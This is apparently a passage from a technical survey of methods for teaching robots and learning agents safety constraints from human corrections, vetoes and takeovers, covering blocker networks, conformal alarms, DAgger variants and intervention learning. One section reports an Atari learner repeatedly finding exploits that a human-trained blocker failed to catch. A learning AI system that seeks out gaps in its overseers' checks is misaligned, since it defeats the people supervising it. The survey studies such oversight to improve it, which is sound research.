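*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts an upper limit on how many corrections a learner needs to learn a constraint. Each correction gives a direction, such as "left" or "down", but not how far to go. The robots use *model predictive control*, or MPC, which means they plan a short stretch ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. The designer specifies that a weighted sum of features, such as angle and speed, must stay below a limit, and the robot learns the weights.

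With two weights, each candidate constraint is a point on a plane, and the candidates initially fill a square. The robot acts on one candidate until the supervisor pushes it, say, to the left. Xie and colleagues assume that the supervisor's pushes, on average, improve the plan according to the true constraint, and that safety counts for more as the robot nears the boundary. The robot therefore discards every candidate under which a push to the left makes the plan worse, since those candidates must be wrong. They all lie on one side of a straight line.

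The method often rules out further candidates because it assumes that the supervisor corrects the robot in time. If the robot's plan would already be unsafe under a candidate, that candidate must be wrong too.

The line from the push always runs through the candidate that the robot was using, because the robot had chosen the best plan for that candidate, and a tiny push in any direction barely changes how good the plan is under it. If the candidate is near the edge of the remaining area, the line may remove only a small part of that area. To avoid this, the robot picks as its candidate the centre of the largest ellipse that fits inside the area. Xie and colleagues prove that each correction then removes at least 1/r of what remains, where r is the number of weights. With five weights, that is at least a fifth.

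The supervisor accepts any constraint close enough to the right one, so the acceptable candidates fill a small region. If the assumptions hold, no cut removes this region, so the robot must find an acceptable candidate before the remaining volume shrinks below the region's volume. Let V be the starting volume and v the volume of a ball that fits inside the acceptable region. The number of corrections is at most ln(v/V) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up.

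In a test on a simulated pendulum with two weights, the starting square had an area of 64 and the acceptable region was a circle with an area of about 0.00126. Shrinking the first area to the second takes 15.6 halvings, so the limit is 16 corrections. (The paper prints 17.28, which does not follow from the settings it gives.) Over 50 runs with a simulated supervisor, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average. A comparison method that also used the size of each correction needed 240. For a simulated two-joint arm with five weights, the formula gives a limit of 69, and the method needed 25 to 30.

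With two weights, then, every correction gives at least 1 bit of information. That minimum falls quickly as weights are added to the constraint, to 0.074 bits with 20 weights. The limit on the total number of corrections grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of weights.

Fifteen volunteers then tried the method. They taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot, and succeeded in 89% of trials on each task, with an average of about 16 corrections per success. On a real arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of 6.9 corrections. Most failures came from pushes in the wrong direction. A wrong push can eliminate the right answer, and the method never restores a discarded candidate.

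The drone learned only part of the gate, because corrections reveal only the parts of a boundary that the learner approaches. The drone's targets were all above the gate, so it kept drifting towards the top edge, and most of the corrections happened there. The learned boundary matched the top edge but missed the bottom one, so a target below the gate would have sent the drone into a part of the frame it had not learned.

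The method does not use vetoes. The supervisor can press an emergency stop and restart the robot from a safe place, but a stop has no direction, so it does not produce a cut. Xie and colleagues also tested an alternative that treats each intervention like a stop, as a sign that the robot is close to the boundary. When the simulated supervisor stepped in early, far from the boundary, the alternative learned the wrong weights, but the directional method still found the right ones.

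### The cost of watching for vetoes

Even with a limit of 16 corrections, the supervisor could have to watch for any length of time between them. Saunders and colleagues measured that time. They wanted to replace the supervisor with a *blocker*, a neural network that imitates the supervisor's vetoes. It takes in the game screen and the learner's proposed action, and it blocks the action if a danger score passes a threshold. They chose the threshold to avoid missing any catastrophes, even though the blocker would then block some actions needlessly.

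They tried this on three Atari games and chose what counted as a catastrophe in each. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. In all three, a supervisor could avert the catastrophe at the last moment without being good at the game. After about 4.5 hours of human oversight, the blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

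Learners with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while learners without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on learners it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. But the blocker could never be switched off, because a learner that had mastered Pong still attempted the forbidden move about once in every hundred games. Further training kept overwriting what the learner had learned.

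The results were worse in Road Runner, where the player runs from a coyote. Dying at the right moment lets the player replay part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second, and learners often come to exploit this. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing so, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker apparently did not recognise the danger in that unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level of a learner with no oversight.

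The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting label errors in the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker. The retrained blocker still didn't prevent every death, but the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Label errors matter this much partly because a missed veto is recorded as permission, and a learner seeking reward will eventually find the action that was wrongly permitted.

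Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time by multiplying three numbers:

time = seconds per frame × frames watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per frame, the learner attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the blocker needed 120 examples to learn a simple rule, "stay away from the bottom of the screen". At those rates, collecting the examples takes 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The total is low because the learner attempted catastrophes often. Once it had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

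The reason is that rarer vetoes yield less information per frame. At one attempt in 166 frames, a veto carries 7.4 bits, and the average frame yields 0.053. At one in 100,000, a veto carries 16.6 bits, but the average frame yields only 0.00018, about 300 times less. As the learner gets safer, an hour of the supervisor's time therefore yields less information, even though each veto carries more. Oddly, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a learner that picks up the rule faster can increase the human time needed to train the blocker.

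Some dangers also take a long time to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner of that period might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge to fall off. Watching every frame, at 0.8 seconds each, would take a person two and a half years.

Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the supervisor's work. The learner could look for catastrophes early on, while the supervisor is there to block them, or practise causing them in a simulator. The supervisor could also explain each veto, which takes longer but might reduce the number needed. Or the supervisor could take breaks when the learner is far from danger. A program would then have to decide when to call the supervisor back, and it could not miss a single new kind of catastrophe. Such a program may be as hard to build as the blocker.

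### A warning system from a few dozen stops

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, need far fewer vetoes and can guarantee how often their system will miss a danger, but they give up the aim of catching every one. A person watches recordings or simulations of a robot and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The program stores the state in which each stopped run ended, and later raises an alarm when the robot comes too close to any of those states.

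They set the threshold for "too close" with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past examples to guarantee an error rate. Suppose there are 25 stopped runs. For each stored state, the program measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the other 24. It sorts the 25 distances from smallest to largest and takes, for example, the 24th as the alarm threshold. If a 26th run that will end in a stop comes from the same robot under the same conditions, its final state is as likely as any of the others to be unusually far from its nearest neighbour. The chance that it falls within the threshold is at least 24/26, so the chance that the alarm misses it is at most 2/26, or 7.7%.

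The proof holds for a dangerous region of any shape. With N stops, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so guaranteeing 5% takes 19 stops, 1% takes 99, and 0.1% takes 999. This rate is an average over all the sets of stops the person might have supplied, and the rate for a particular set can be somewhat higher or lower.

The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms either, and an alarm that sounded all the time would never miss a danger. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also store states from the safe runs and judge each new state by whether it is closer to the dangerous examples or to the safe ones. In a simulated test with 25 dangerous examples, this worked about as well as the best standard classifier they tried and better than the others.

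In that test, a simulated quadcopter flew among obstacles it could not detect, and the program ended each run automatically at a collision. For a test with human stops, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed bound to miss it. The program had only the camera images. Across 20 random splits of the data, its average miss rate stayed within the guarantee.

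An alarm is more useful if the robot can respond to it. Feldman and colleagues had the quadcopter check whether its planned path would set off the alarm and, if so, steer towards a flight that had ended safely. Collisions fell from 52% of runs to 14%. Simply forbidding the quadcopter to enter the alarm region worked less well, with collisions in 32% of runs. That rule changed where the quadcopter flew, and it began to hit the corners of obstacles, where there were few earlier examples. One researcher also reviewed 100 simulated flights through a furnished room and stopped 52 of them. In 30 real flights with the resulting system, the quadcopter flew higher over a table and no longer tried to pass through a ladder.

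The guarantee holds only for a robot whose behaviour stays the same. The corner collisions happened because the Road Runner learner kept changing its behaviour until it found something the blocker had not seen. The guarantee also weakens if the conditions change. In one simulation, all the examples came from flights that started in one half of a room, and the miss rate climbed well above the intended 5% as more of the later flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the examples came from the other half, the miss rate stayed close to 5%.

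The number of runs needed to collect these stops depends on how often the robot fails. A quadcopter that crashes in half of its runs provides 25 examples in about 50 runs. One that crashes in 1% of its runs would need about 2,500 runs, and a person would have to watch all of them.

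## The DAgger family: teaching the learner on its own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets the supervisor's advice on the states that the learner reaches by its own actions, which demonstrations hardly cover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced it as a loop:

1. The supervisor demonstrates the task, and the learner trains a first policy by behaviour cloning.
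2. The learner runs its current policy. For every state it reaches, the supervisor records the action they would have taken there.
3. These new state-action pairs join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
4. The learner trains a new policy on the whole dataset and goes back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the designer keeps whichever policy did best in testing.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned the slow route but strays from tile 3 onto tile 7, which the demonstrations don't cover. Under DAgger, the supervisor adds the pair "on tile 7, move back to tile 3" to the training data, and the next policy can return to the route. But the label doesn't move the robot, which still takes the action its current policy chose. If tile 7 is off limits, the robot has already broken the rule by entering it. Like a correction, the label also doesn't specify whether tile 7 is off limits.

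Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart could fall off. A person supplied the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to predict it from a shrunken image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. With behaviour cloning, extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the person drove nearly the same lap each time. After 5 rounds of DAgger the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did.

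In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program acted as supervisor, the cloned Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get past one when right next to it. With DAgger, Mario also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labelled those states.

### How copying errors add up

Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs at most 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with the supervisor in a fraction ε of the states that the supervisor visits. At each step, the learner has a chance of roughly ε of making its first mistake. That mistake may lead to states missing from the data, where the learner could keep making mistakes until the task ends, at a cost of up to T. This could happen at any of the T steps, so the expected extra cost is at most T × ε × T, or T²ε. With an error rate of 1 in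 1,000, this bound is 10 for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step task. Ross and colleagues cite examples in which the cost actually grows with the square of the task's length.

DAgger's bound uses a different ε, the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. It also uses a *recovery cost*, u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards.

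The bound comes from comparing a series of runs. In the first, the supervisor drives all the way. In the second, the learner takes the first step and the supervisor does the rest. The learner takes one more step in each run after that, until it drives all the way. At each added step, the learner disagrees with the supervisor with an average probability of ε, and a disagreement adds at most u to the cost. There are T added steps, so the learner's extra cost is at most uTε. If u is 2, this is 0.2 for the 100-step task and 0.4 for the 200-step one.

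A car that has drifted half a metre can soon return to its lane, so u is small. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to T²ε. Mistakes that break a safety constraint are often just as hard to recover from.

The bound is useful only if the learner makes few mistakes in its own states. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of DAgger's policies will have an error rate close to the lowest that any single policy could achieve across all rounds. The proof assumes that the measure of error is strongly convex, or roughly shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally do not satisfy this condition.

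### Counting whole runs

The contrast between T² and T was for years the standard theoretical argument for interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this contrast makes behaviour cloning look worse than it is.

They measure the learner's *shortfall*, the average amount by which its total reward per run falls below the supervisor's. The learner chooses from a class of B policies that includes the supervisor's own, and the total reward for a run is between 0 and R. Earlier analyses gave behaviour cloning a shortfall of about R × T × ln B / n after n demonstrations, and DAgger one of about u × T × ln B / n after n labelled runs. For behaviour cloning, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

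shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2B/δ) / n

The task length T no longer appears directly, but R may be larger for longer tasks. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as with DAgger.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the supervisor pass through exactly the same states. So the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whether the learner or the supervisor chooses the actions, and training on demonstrations alone is enough to make it small. After a disagreement, a run may go completely wrong, but it can't lose more than R. The result requires training the policy to give higher probability to the supervisor's actions, which is already common practice.

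Foster and colleagues also construct a task with two states and two actions in which every method, interactive or not, has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n, even though mistakes are easy to recover from. So no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning in general when data is counted by the number of runs. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

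Interaction can still help if the learner uses a separate policy for each time step, but few practical systems do. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the learner could copy the supervisor perfectly given enough data. This assumption fails for the driver who brakes for a child that the learner can't detect. A linear controller probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering in Super Tux Kart either, which may be why extra laps didn't help there. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not account for such mismatches.

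The bound above also assumes a supervisor who always does the same thing in the same state. For supervisors who vary, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and interaction does not improve that rate in general.

### Counting labelled states

Counting per run assumes that the supervisor labels every state in the run. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states instead. Its algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, has the supervisor label it with the right action, and updates the policy before the next run. Li and Zhang argue that delaying these updates to label a whole run at once can multiply the number of labels needed by T.

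After N queries, with probability at least 1 − δ, STAGGER guarantees that

shortfall ≤ u × T × (ln B + 2 ln(1/δ)) / N

Consider a task with 100 steps, a maximum total reward of 100, a recovery cost of 2 and a class of about 22,000 policies, so that ln B is 10. We want a shortfall of at most 1. Ignoring constants and the terms in δ, the two bounds give:

| | Behaviour cloning | STAGGER |
|---|---|---|
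| Shortfall | R × ln B / n | u × T × ln B / N |
| Data needed for a shortfall of 1 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 demonstrations | 2 × 100 × 10 = 2,000 queries |
| States the supervisor must label | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 | 2,000 |

STAGGER needs 50 times fewer labels than behaviour cloning, which is the ratio of R to u when T and R are equal. Behaviour cloning would therefore be the better choice only if a query took the supervisor more than 50 times as much effort as one step of a demonstration. If one mistake could lose the entire reward, u would be 100, and STAGGER would need 100,000 queries and lose its advantage. The 2,000 queries also require 2,000 runs by a partly trained learner, which could do damage during those runs. The bound does not include this risk or the runs themselves.

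Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated walking and running tasks, with trained neural networks as supervisors. STAGGER often matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, although its advantage was smaller on the two easier tasks. A factor of two is far below the 50 in our example, but the bounds describe worst cases and need not predict the ratio in any particular task. (A variant, WARM-STAGGER, starts from a set of demonstrations.)

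### When the person decides to take over

These analyses assume that the supervisor's labels are right. Kelly and colleagues doubt that people can label well while the learner drives. Under plain DAgger, the person turns the wheel and the car does not respond, because the computer only records the movement. Some versions make a weighted random choice at each instant between the person's action and the learner's. The car then responds to the person only some of the time, which feels like a lag in the steering, and people may change how they drive to compensate.

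In Kelly and colleagues' simulated driving test, DAgger's results became erratic in later rounds, as the coin flips gave the learner control more often. They suspect that the apparent lag made the labels less accurate. Their method, HG-DAgger, gives the driver full control during a correction, and it learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

In the first 5,000 recorded samples of each test on the real car, the car had one collision and left the road six times with behaviour cloning. With DAgger it had one collision and left the road once, and with HG-DAgger it did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving for firm conclusions.

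HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for *doubt*. The learner is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each propose an action, and doubt is the spread of their proposals. The proposals tend to be similar in states like those in the training data and to differ elsewhere, so doubt indicates how unfamiliar a state is. The program records the doubt each time the driver takes over. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values, because the learner is closer to its finished form during the later takeovers.

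Designers can therefore derive the threshold from the takeovers instead of guessing it. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the finished policy in states on either side of the threshold. Per metre, it collided 12 times as often and left the road 20 times as often when it started above the threshold as when it started below. A threshold three times higher would have marked dangerous parts of the road as safe. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but suggest that a later system could use it to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

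HG-DAgger needs someone to watch all the time and react quickly, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't do this. Its training data also leave out everything that happened before the takeover, and later methods try to recover some of that information.

### When the robot asks for help

Robot-gated methods try to free the supervisor from watching the learner. SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), adds a second model that predicts, without consulting the supervisor, whether the learner's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. When it predicts a larger difference, the supervisor takes control. According to a summary in *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025), the supervisor's actions train the learner's policy, and the record of who was in control trains the second model.

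The size of the difference between two actions doesn't always reflect how much it matters. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot gripper, which can safely take many different paths through empty space but has to be precise when it closes on an object. SafeDAgger can also pass control back and forth rapidly when the predicted difference hovers around the limit. Its successor, LazyDAgger, avoids this by using a higher limit for calling the supervisor than for letting the learner resume.

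EnsembleDAgger uses the doubt measure that HG-DAgger later adopted. The learner may act only while its doubt is below a threshold, so it calls the supervisor in unfamiliar states, and the supervisor's actions there become training data. Kelly and colleagues point out that EnsembleDAgger includes no method for choosing the threshold. Familiar states can also be risky. A robot that feeds someone may have brought the spoon to their mouth many times, but that step still leaves little room for error.

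ThriftyDAgger therefore hands control to the supervisor in states that are unfamiliar or risky. It trains a network to estimate the chance of completing the task from the current state, with sooner successes counting for more, and defines risk as 1 minus that estimate. The designer chooses how often to request help, such as 1% of the time. The program then sets the thresholds for unfamiliarity and risk so that only the top 1% of states visited so far exceed each one. The supervisor keeps control until the learner would choose a similar action and the risk is low. Only the supervisor's actions train the policy, but data from when the learner is in control also helps to train the risk estimate.

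Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder. The first two columns of numbers are averages per successful training run, and the last is the finished policy's success rate without help.

| Method | Interventions | Supervisor's actions | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | none | none | 24 |
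| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisor least often but kept them at the controls longest. It received about twice as many supervisor actions per run as HG-DAgger, so the extra data may explain part of its lead. Removing either the unfamiliarity test or the risk test reduced successes to 49.

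The savings were clearer in a study with ten people who each looked after three simulated robots. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a robot requested help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and people stepped in 7.9 times. With HG-DAgger, where people watched all three robots and had no card game, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and people stepped in 10.6 times. SafeDAgger interrupted people 22 times, and the robots completed only 3 tasks.

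The budget can also be too small to cover all the dangerous states. The program compares each state with others the robot has visited, so the number of requests depends mainly on how much help the designer wants to give. If 5% of the states are dangerous and the budget is 1%, the robot will not ask for help in many of the dangerous ones.

### Newer ways to choose the moment

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show that a learner's uncertainty can be an unreliable guide to when it needs help. In a driving simulation, the supervisor would have intervened when the car in front suddenly turned right, but the learner did not ask for help because its networks agreed with one another. Later, it asked for help on a curve it could already handle.

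AIM learns to predict when the supervisor would step in. After two fully supervised runs, it trains a network to assign −1 to the supervisor's actions and +1 to learner actions that differ from them by more than a threshold. It also passes part of a high score back to earlier steps, so the learner can request help before making a mistake. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions receive +1 and it requests help less often. The policy is trained only on the supervisor's actions, though steps where the learner is in control also help train the scoring network.

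In the driving simulator, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the supervisor's time. AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, close to the supervisor's 84%. HG-DAgger reached 61%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. However, HG-DAgger's limit included the steps the supervisor spent watching as well as driving, so it collected only about 900 supervisor actions, compared with 1,900 for AIM.

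The supervisor in these tests was a neural network. During the two supervised runs, it stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the learner's, as AIM assumes. A person might let a harmless difference pass or notice a dangerous one late, but Cai and colleagues did not test AIM with people. AIM's score also comes mainly from states in which the supervisor has already taken control, so a new kind of hazard might not raise the score.

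In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), a separate model, rather than the learner's own networks, determines when the robot calls the supervisor. This model, trained on many robot tasks, takes the video and an instruction such as "stack the red block on top of the blue block" and estimates how much of the task is complete. The robot calls the supervisor if this estimate falls sharply over a short period, as when the robot drops an object, or fails to rise over a longer one, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp. The supervisor then finishes the run, and the supervisor's actions join the original demonstrations as training data.

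This kind of gate doesn't need retraining each time the policy changes. Li and colleagues chose one set of thresholds in simulation and used it for four tasks with a real robot arm. After two rounds of corrections, the robot's success rate without help rose from 65% to 80% for stacking blocks, from 20% to 40% for putting a marker in a cup, from 35% to 45% for moving a slice of bread, and from 75% to 90% for emptying a basket. Each figure comes from only 20 runs. ThriftyDAgger did slightly better on the bread task, at 50%, and worse on the others.

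Li and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that the robot asks for help only after signs of failure appear, sometimes several seconds later. The method therefore suits mistakes that can be undone, such as dropping a block, better than irreversible accidents.

In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor decides when to intervene but does not get full control. The robot executes a weighted average of the supervisor's action and its own. The supervisor's weight grows when the two actions point in different directions, when the state is unfamiliar to the robot, or when the supervisor pushes harder. The blended action goes into the training data.

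When two of the researchers supplied the corrections, BlenDAgger's policy put a can in a cupboard in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger, and scooped almonds into a bag in 50%, compared with 15%. Smith and colleagues suggest this was because the robot moved more smoothly when control passed between the human and the robot, and because the corrections stayed closer to movements already in its training data. Fourteen novices also collected data faster with BlenDAgger, but their corrections improved the policies much less than the researchers' did. Novice corrections collected with HG-DAgger reduced success at the almond task to zero.

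BlenDAgger's records are harder to interpret as evidence of what the supervisor wanted, since on average about half of each stored action came from the robot. If the supervisor pushes directly against the robot's movement, the formula soon gives them nearly all the control, so the stored actions are then mostly theirs. But with a gentler correction, such as nudging the arm to pass further from a glass, they might get only part of the extra distance, and the dataset would then record that smaller distance as correct.

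### Safety while the learner is still learning

DAgger's guarantee applies to the policy the designer keeps at the end, but doesn't cover harm during training. Plain DAgger needs the learner to make mistakes so that the supervisor can label the resulting states. The kart that stopped falling after 15 rounds had fallen in earlier ones, and the game simply put it back on the track. As Lemmel and colleagues note, the danger is greatest early in training, when the learner is least competent.

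Even for the finished policy, the guarantee applies only to average performance. In the worked example, an average shortfall of 1 point out of 100 could mean that the learner loses one point in every run, or that it drives perfectly in 99 runs and loses all 100 points in the hundredth. A safety constraint is supposed to rule out the second case, but both cases satisfy the bound equally well.

A gate can prevent some accidents during training, but most robot-gated methods don't check whether the robot is about to break a rule. Suppose tile 6 is off limits and our robot is about to cross it on the way to the desk. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate would be low, because the robot is likely to deliver the parcel. Reward-DAgger would predict steady progress, unless its model accounted for the tile. EnsembleDAgger would request help only if the state seemed unfamiliar. SafeDAgger and AIM are more likely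 to request help, because they predict whether the supervisor would act differently. But they learn this from earlier data, so the prediction may be wrong if no one has ever corrected the robot near tile 6.

Lemmel and colleagues use a gate that doesn't depend on the learner's experience. Before training, their program computes a *reach-tube*, a region that should contain the supervisor's state at each moment of the task with a chosen level of confidence. The supervisor takes over if the learner leaves the tube or gets too close to its edge. The designer can also check whether the tube overlaps any known unsafe states. In simulated tasks, this method switched control less often than LazyDAgger. The method requires knowing how far into the task the robot is, and if the tube is too narrow, training amounts to little more than behaviour cloning.

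The confidence level describes where the supervisor is likely to go, not which places are safe. On our floor, a tube built from drives along the slow route would trigger a call to the supervisor before the robot reached tile 6. It would also trigger a call at tiles 5, 7 and 8, whether or not they are off limits, because the supervisor never drove there.

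## Reading meaning into timing and silence

HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the supervisor's corrective actions but doesn't use the timing of the takeover or the silence before it. Several other methods use the timing and the silence as training data. Each relies on an assumption about why people step in when they do, and if that assumption is wrong, the robot learns the wrong thing.

### Sorting a run by the moment of takeover

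Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) in *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that the supervisor has in mind a *good-enough region*, a set of tolerable state-action pairs. While the robot stays inside it, the supervisor does nothing, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves, the supervisor takes over and steers it back in.

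If people behave this way, a single takeover is enough to label the whole run. EIL uses three labels:

- *Good enough* covers the learner's steps until shortly before the takeover, or all of them if there was no takeover.
- *Bad* covers the learner's last few steps before the takeover. The designer chooses how many, and can add the start of the recovery, when the robot is still in trouble.
- *Intervention* covers everything the supervisor did while in control.

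The learner's function Q assigns a cost to every action in every state, and its policy picks the action with the lowest cost. EIL turns each label into a condition on Q, using a threshold B that Spencer and colleagues set to 0. In the table, s is the state, a is the recorded action and a′ is any other action.

| Label | Condition | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
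| Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Intervention | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every a′ | max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)), added up over every a′ |

Training adjusts Q to minimize the total penalty. The designer can give the intervention penalties more or less weight than the others, but equal weights worked well in the experiments.

Suppose the delivery robot rolls from the storeroom onto tile 5 and turns towards tile 6, and the supervisor takes over and backs it out. Q currently assigns a cost of 0.4 to the move onto tile 5, −0.3 to the move towards tile 6, and 0.1 to backing out. The move onto tile 5 was good enough, so its cost should be at most 0, and the penalty is 0.4. The move towards tile 6 was bad, so its cost should be at least 0, and the penalty is 0.3. Backing out should have a lower cost than going on, but its cost is 0.4 higher, which adds another 0.4. Training reduces this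 total of 1.1 by lowering the cost of the move onto tile 5, raising the cost of the move towards tile 6, and making backing out the lowest-cost choice on tile 5.

The result depends on how many steps the designer calls bad. With two steps instead of one, the robot would learn to avoid tile 5 as well, whether or not it is off limits.

As written, the penalties are also all 0 when Q is 0 everywhere, so the robot can avoid them without learning anything. A designer can prevent this by requiring a margin, for example that Q be below −1 for good-enough actions and above 1 for bad ones.

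### Stops alone, recoveries alone

EIL collects data in the same kind of loop as DAgger, and Spencer and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for its penalties, provided they are convex. The proof holds for each type of penalty separately, which lets them ask what an AI can learn from each type of data alone.

If the learner uses only the good-enough and bad labels, it needs no corrective actions. An emergency stop is enough for it to learn to stay in the good-enough region about as well as its type of policy can. This is a strong result for such a sparse signal, but the guarantee concerns the penalties, so it doesn't mean much without the margin. It also doesn't ensure that the parcel arrives, since the robot could avoid stops by waiting in the storeroom.

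A learner that uses only the supervisor's actions, as HG-DAgger does, may copy every recovery perfectly and still need rescuing all the time. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the longer version of the work, gives the example of a fork where turning left leads to a place where the supervisor always takes over, and turning right avoids it. The supervisor never acts at the fork itself, so the data show how to recover but not which way to turn. HG-DAgger gives zero penalty both to a policy that always turns left and then recovers properly and to one that always turns right, whereas EIL penalises the policy that turns left.

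On our floor, a robot with this problem would drive onto tile 5 every morning and back out again. But HG-DAgger starts from demonstrations, and these show the robot which way to go if the supervisor passed the fork while recording them. The problem remains at forks that only the learner reaches.

### A small car at a sharp corner

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. At each step, the car chose among 64 short paths. It scored each path by a weighted sum of features, such as the path's curvature and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and EIL had to learn the weights. One person supervised, with instructions to step in as consistently as possible when the car was about to collide or was steering jerkily.

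Each method had 24 rounds of up to 70 steps. The first two columns of numbers show how much data each method needed before the car stopped colliding. The other columns describe the car's driving after all 24 rounds. Jerkiness measures how much the steering angle changed.

| Method | Supervisor's samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
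| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

Behaviour cloning never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them with half as much data as EIL and stayed slightly further from obstacles, but its steering was 60% jerkier than EIL's, and the car weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which was mostly sharp recovery manoeuvres. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches in which the supervisor had not intervened.

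EIL therefore did better on comfort here, and HG-DAgger did better on the measures closest to safety. Neither result is firm, because the test used only one supervisor and one corner. In simulation, EIL needed the least data of the four methods. The supervisor was also enforcing two standards, but EIL gives the same "bad" label to a car about to hit a wall and a car that is only steering roughly. Q does not capture the difference between a safety constraint and a matter of taste unless the features separate them.

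In the simulated tests, a supervising program stepped in whenever the cost of the learner's action passed a set limit, so Spencer and colleagues could vary how strict it was. A very strict supervisor was nearly always in control, which amounts to behaviour cloning, while a very lax one gave the learner almost nothing to learn from. The best results came from a limit in between.

The supervisor also needs to be consistent. In a simulated racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a neural network supervisor that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. EIL then labelled some bad states as good and some good ones as bad. Both EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human supervisor might have a similar effect.

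### Is it worth the trouble of stepping in?

EIL treats a takeover as the crossing of a fixed line. But people may let a small mistake go if stepping in is a nuisance, and they usually have to decide before they see what the robot will do next. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build both considerations into a formula. If the supervisor would take the action a in state s, then

probability of stepping in = Φ(Q(s, a) − E − c)

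In this formula Q is a value, so higher is better, unlike in EIL.

- Q(s, a) is how good the supervisor's own action would be, counting its later consequences.
- E is the average value of what the supervisor expects the robot to do. It depends on the supervisor's *mental model* of the robot, which may differ from the robot's real policy.
- c is the effort of stepping in, on the same scale as the values.
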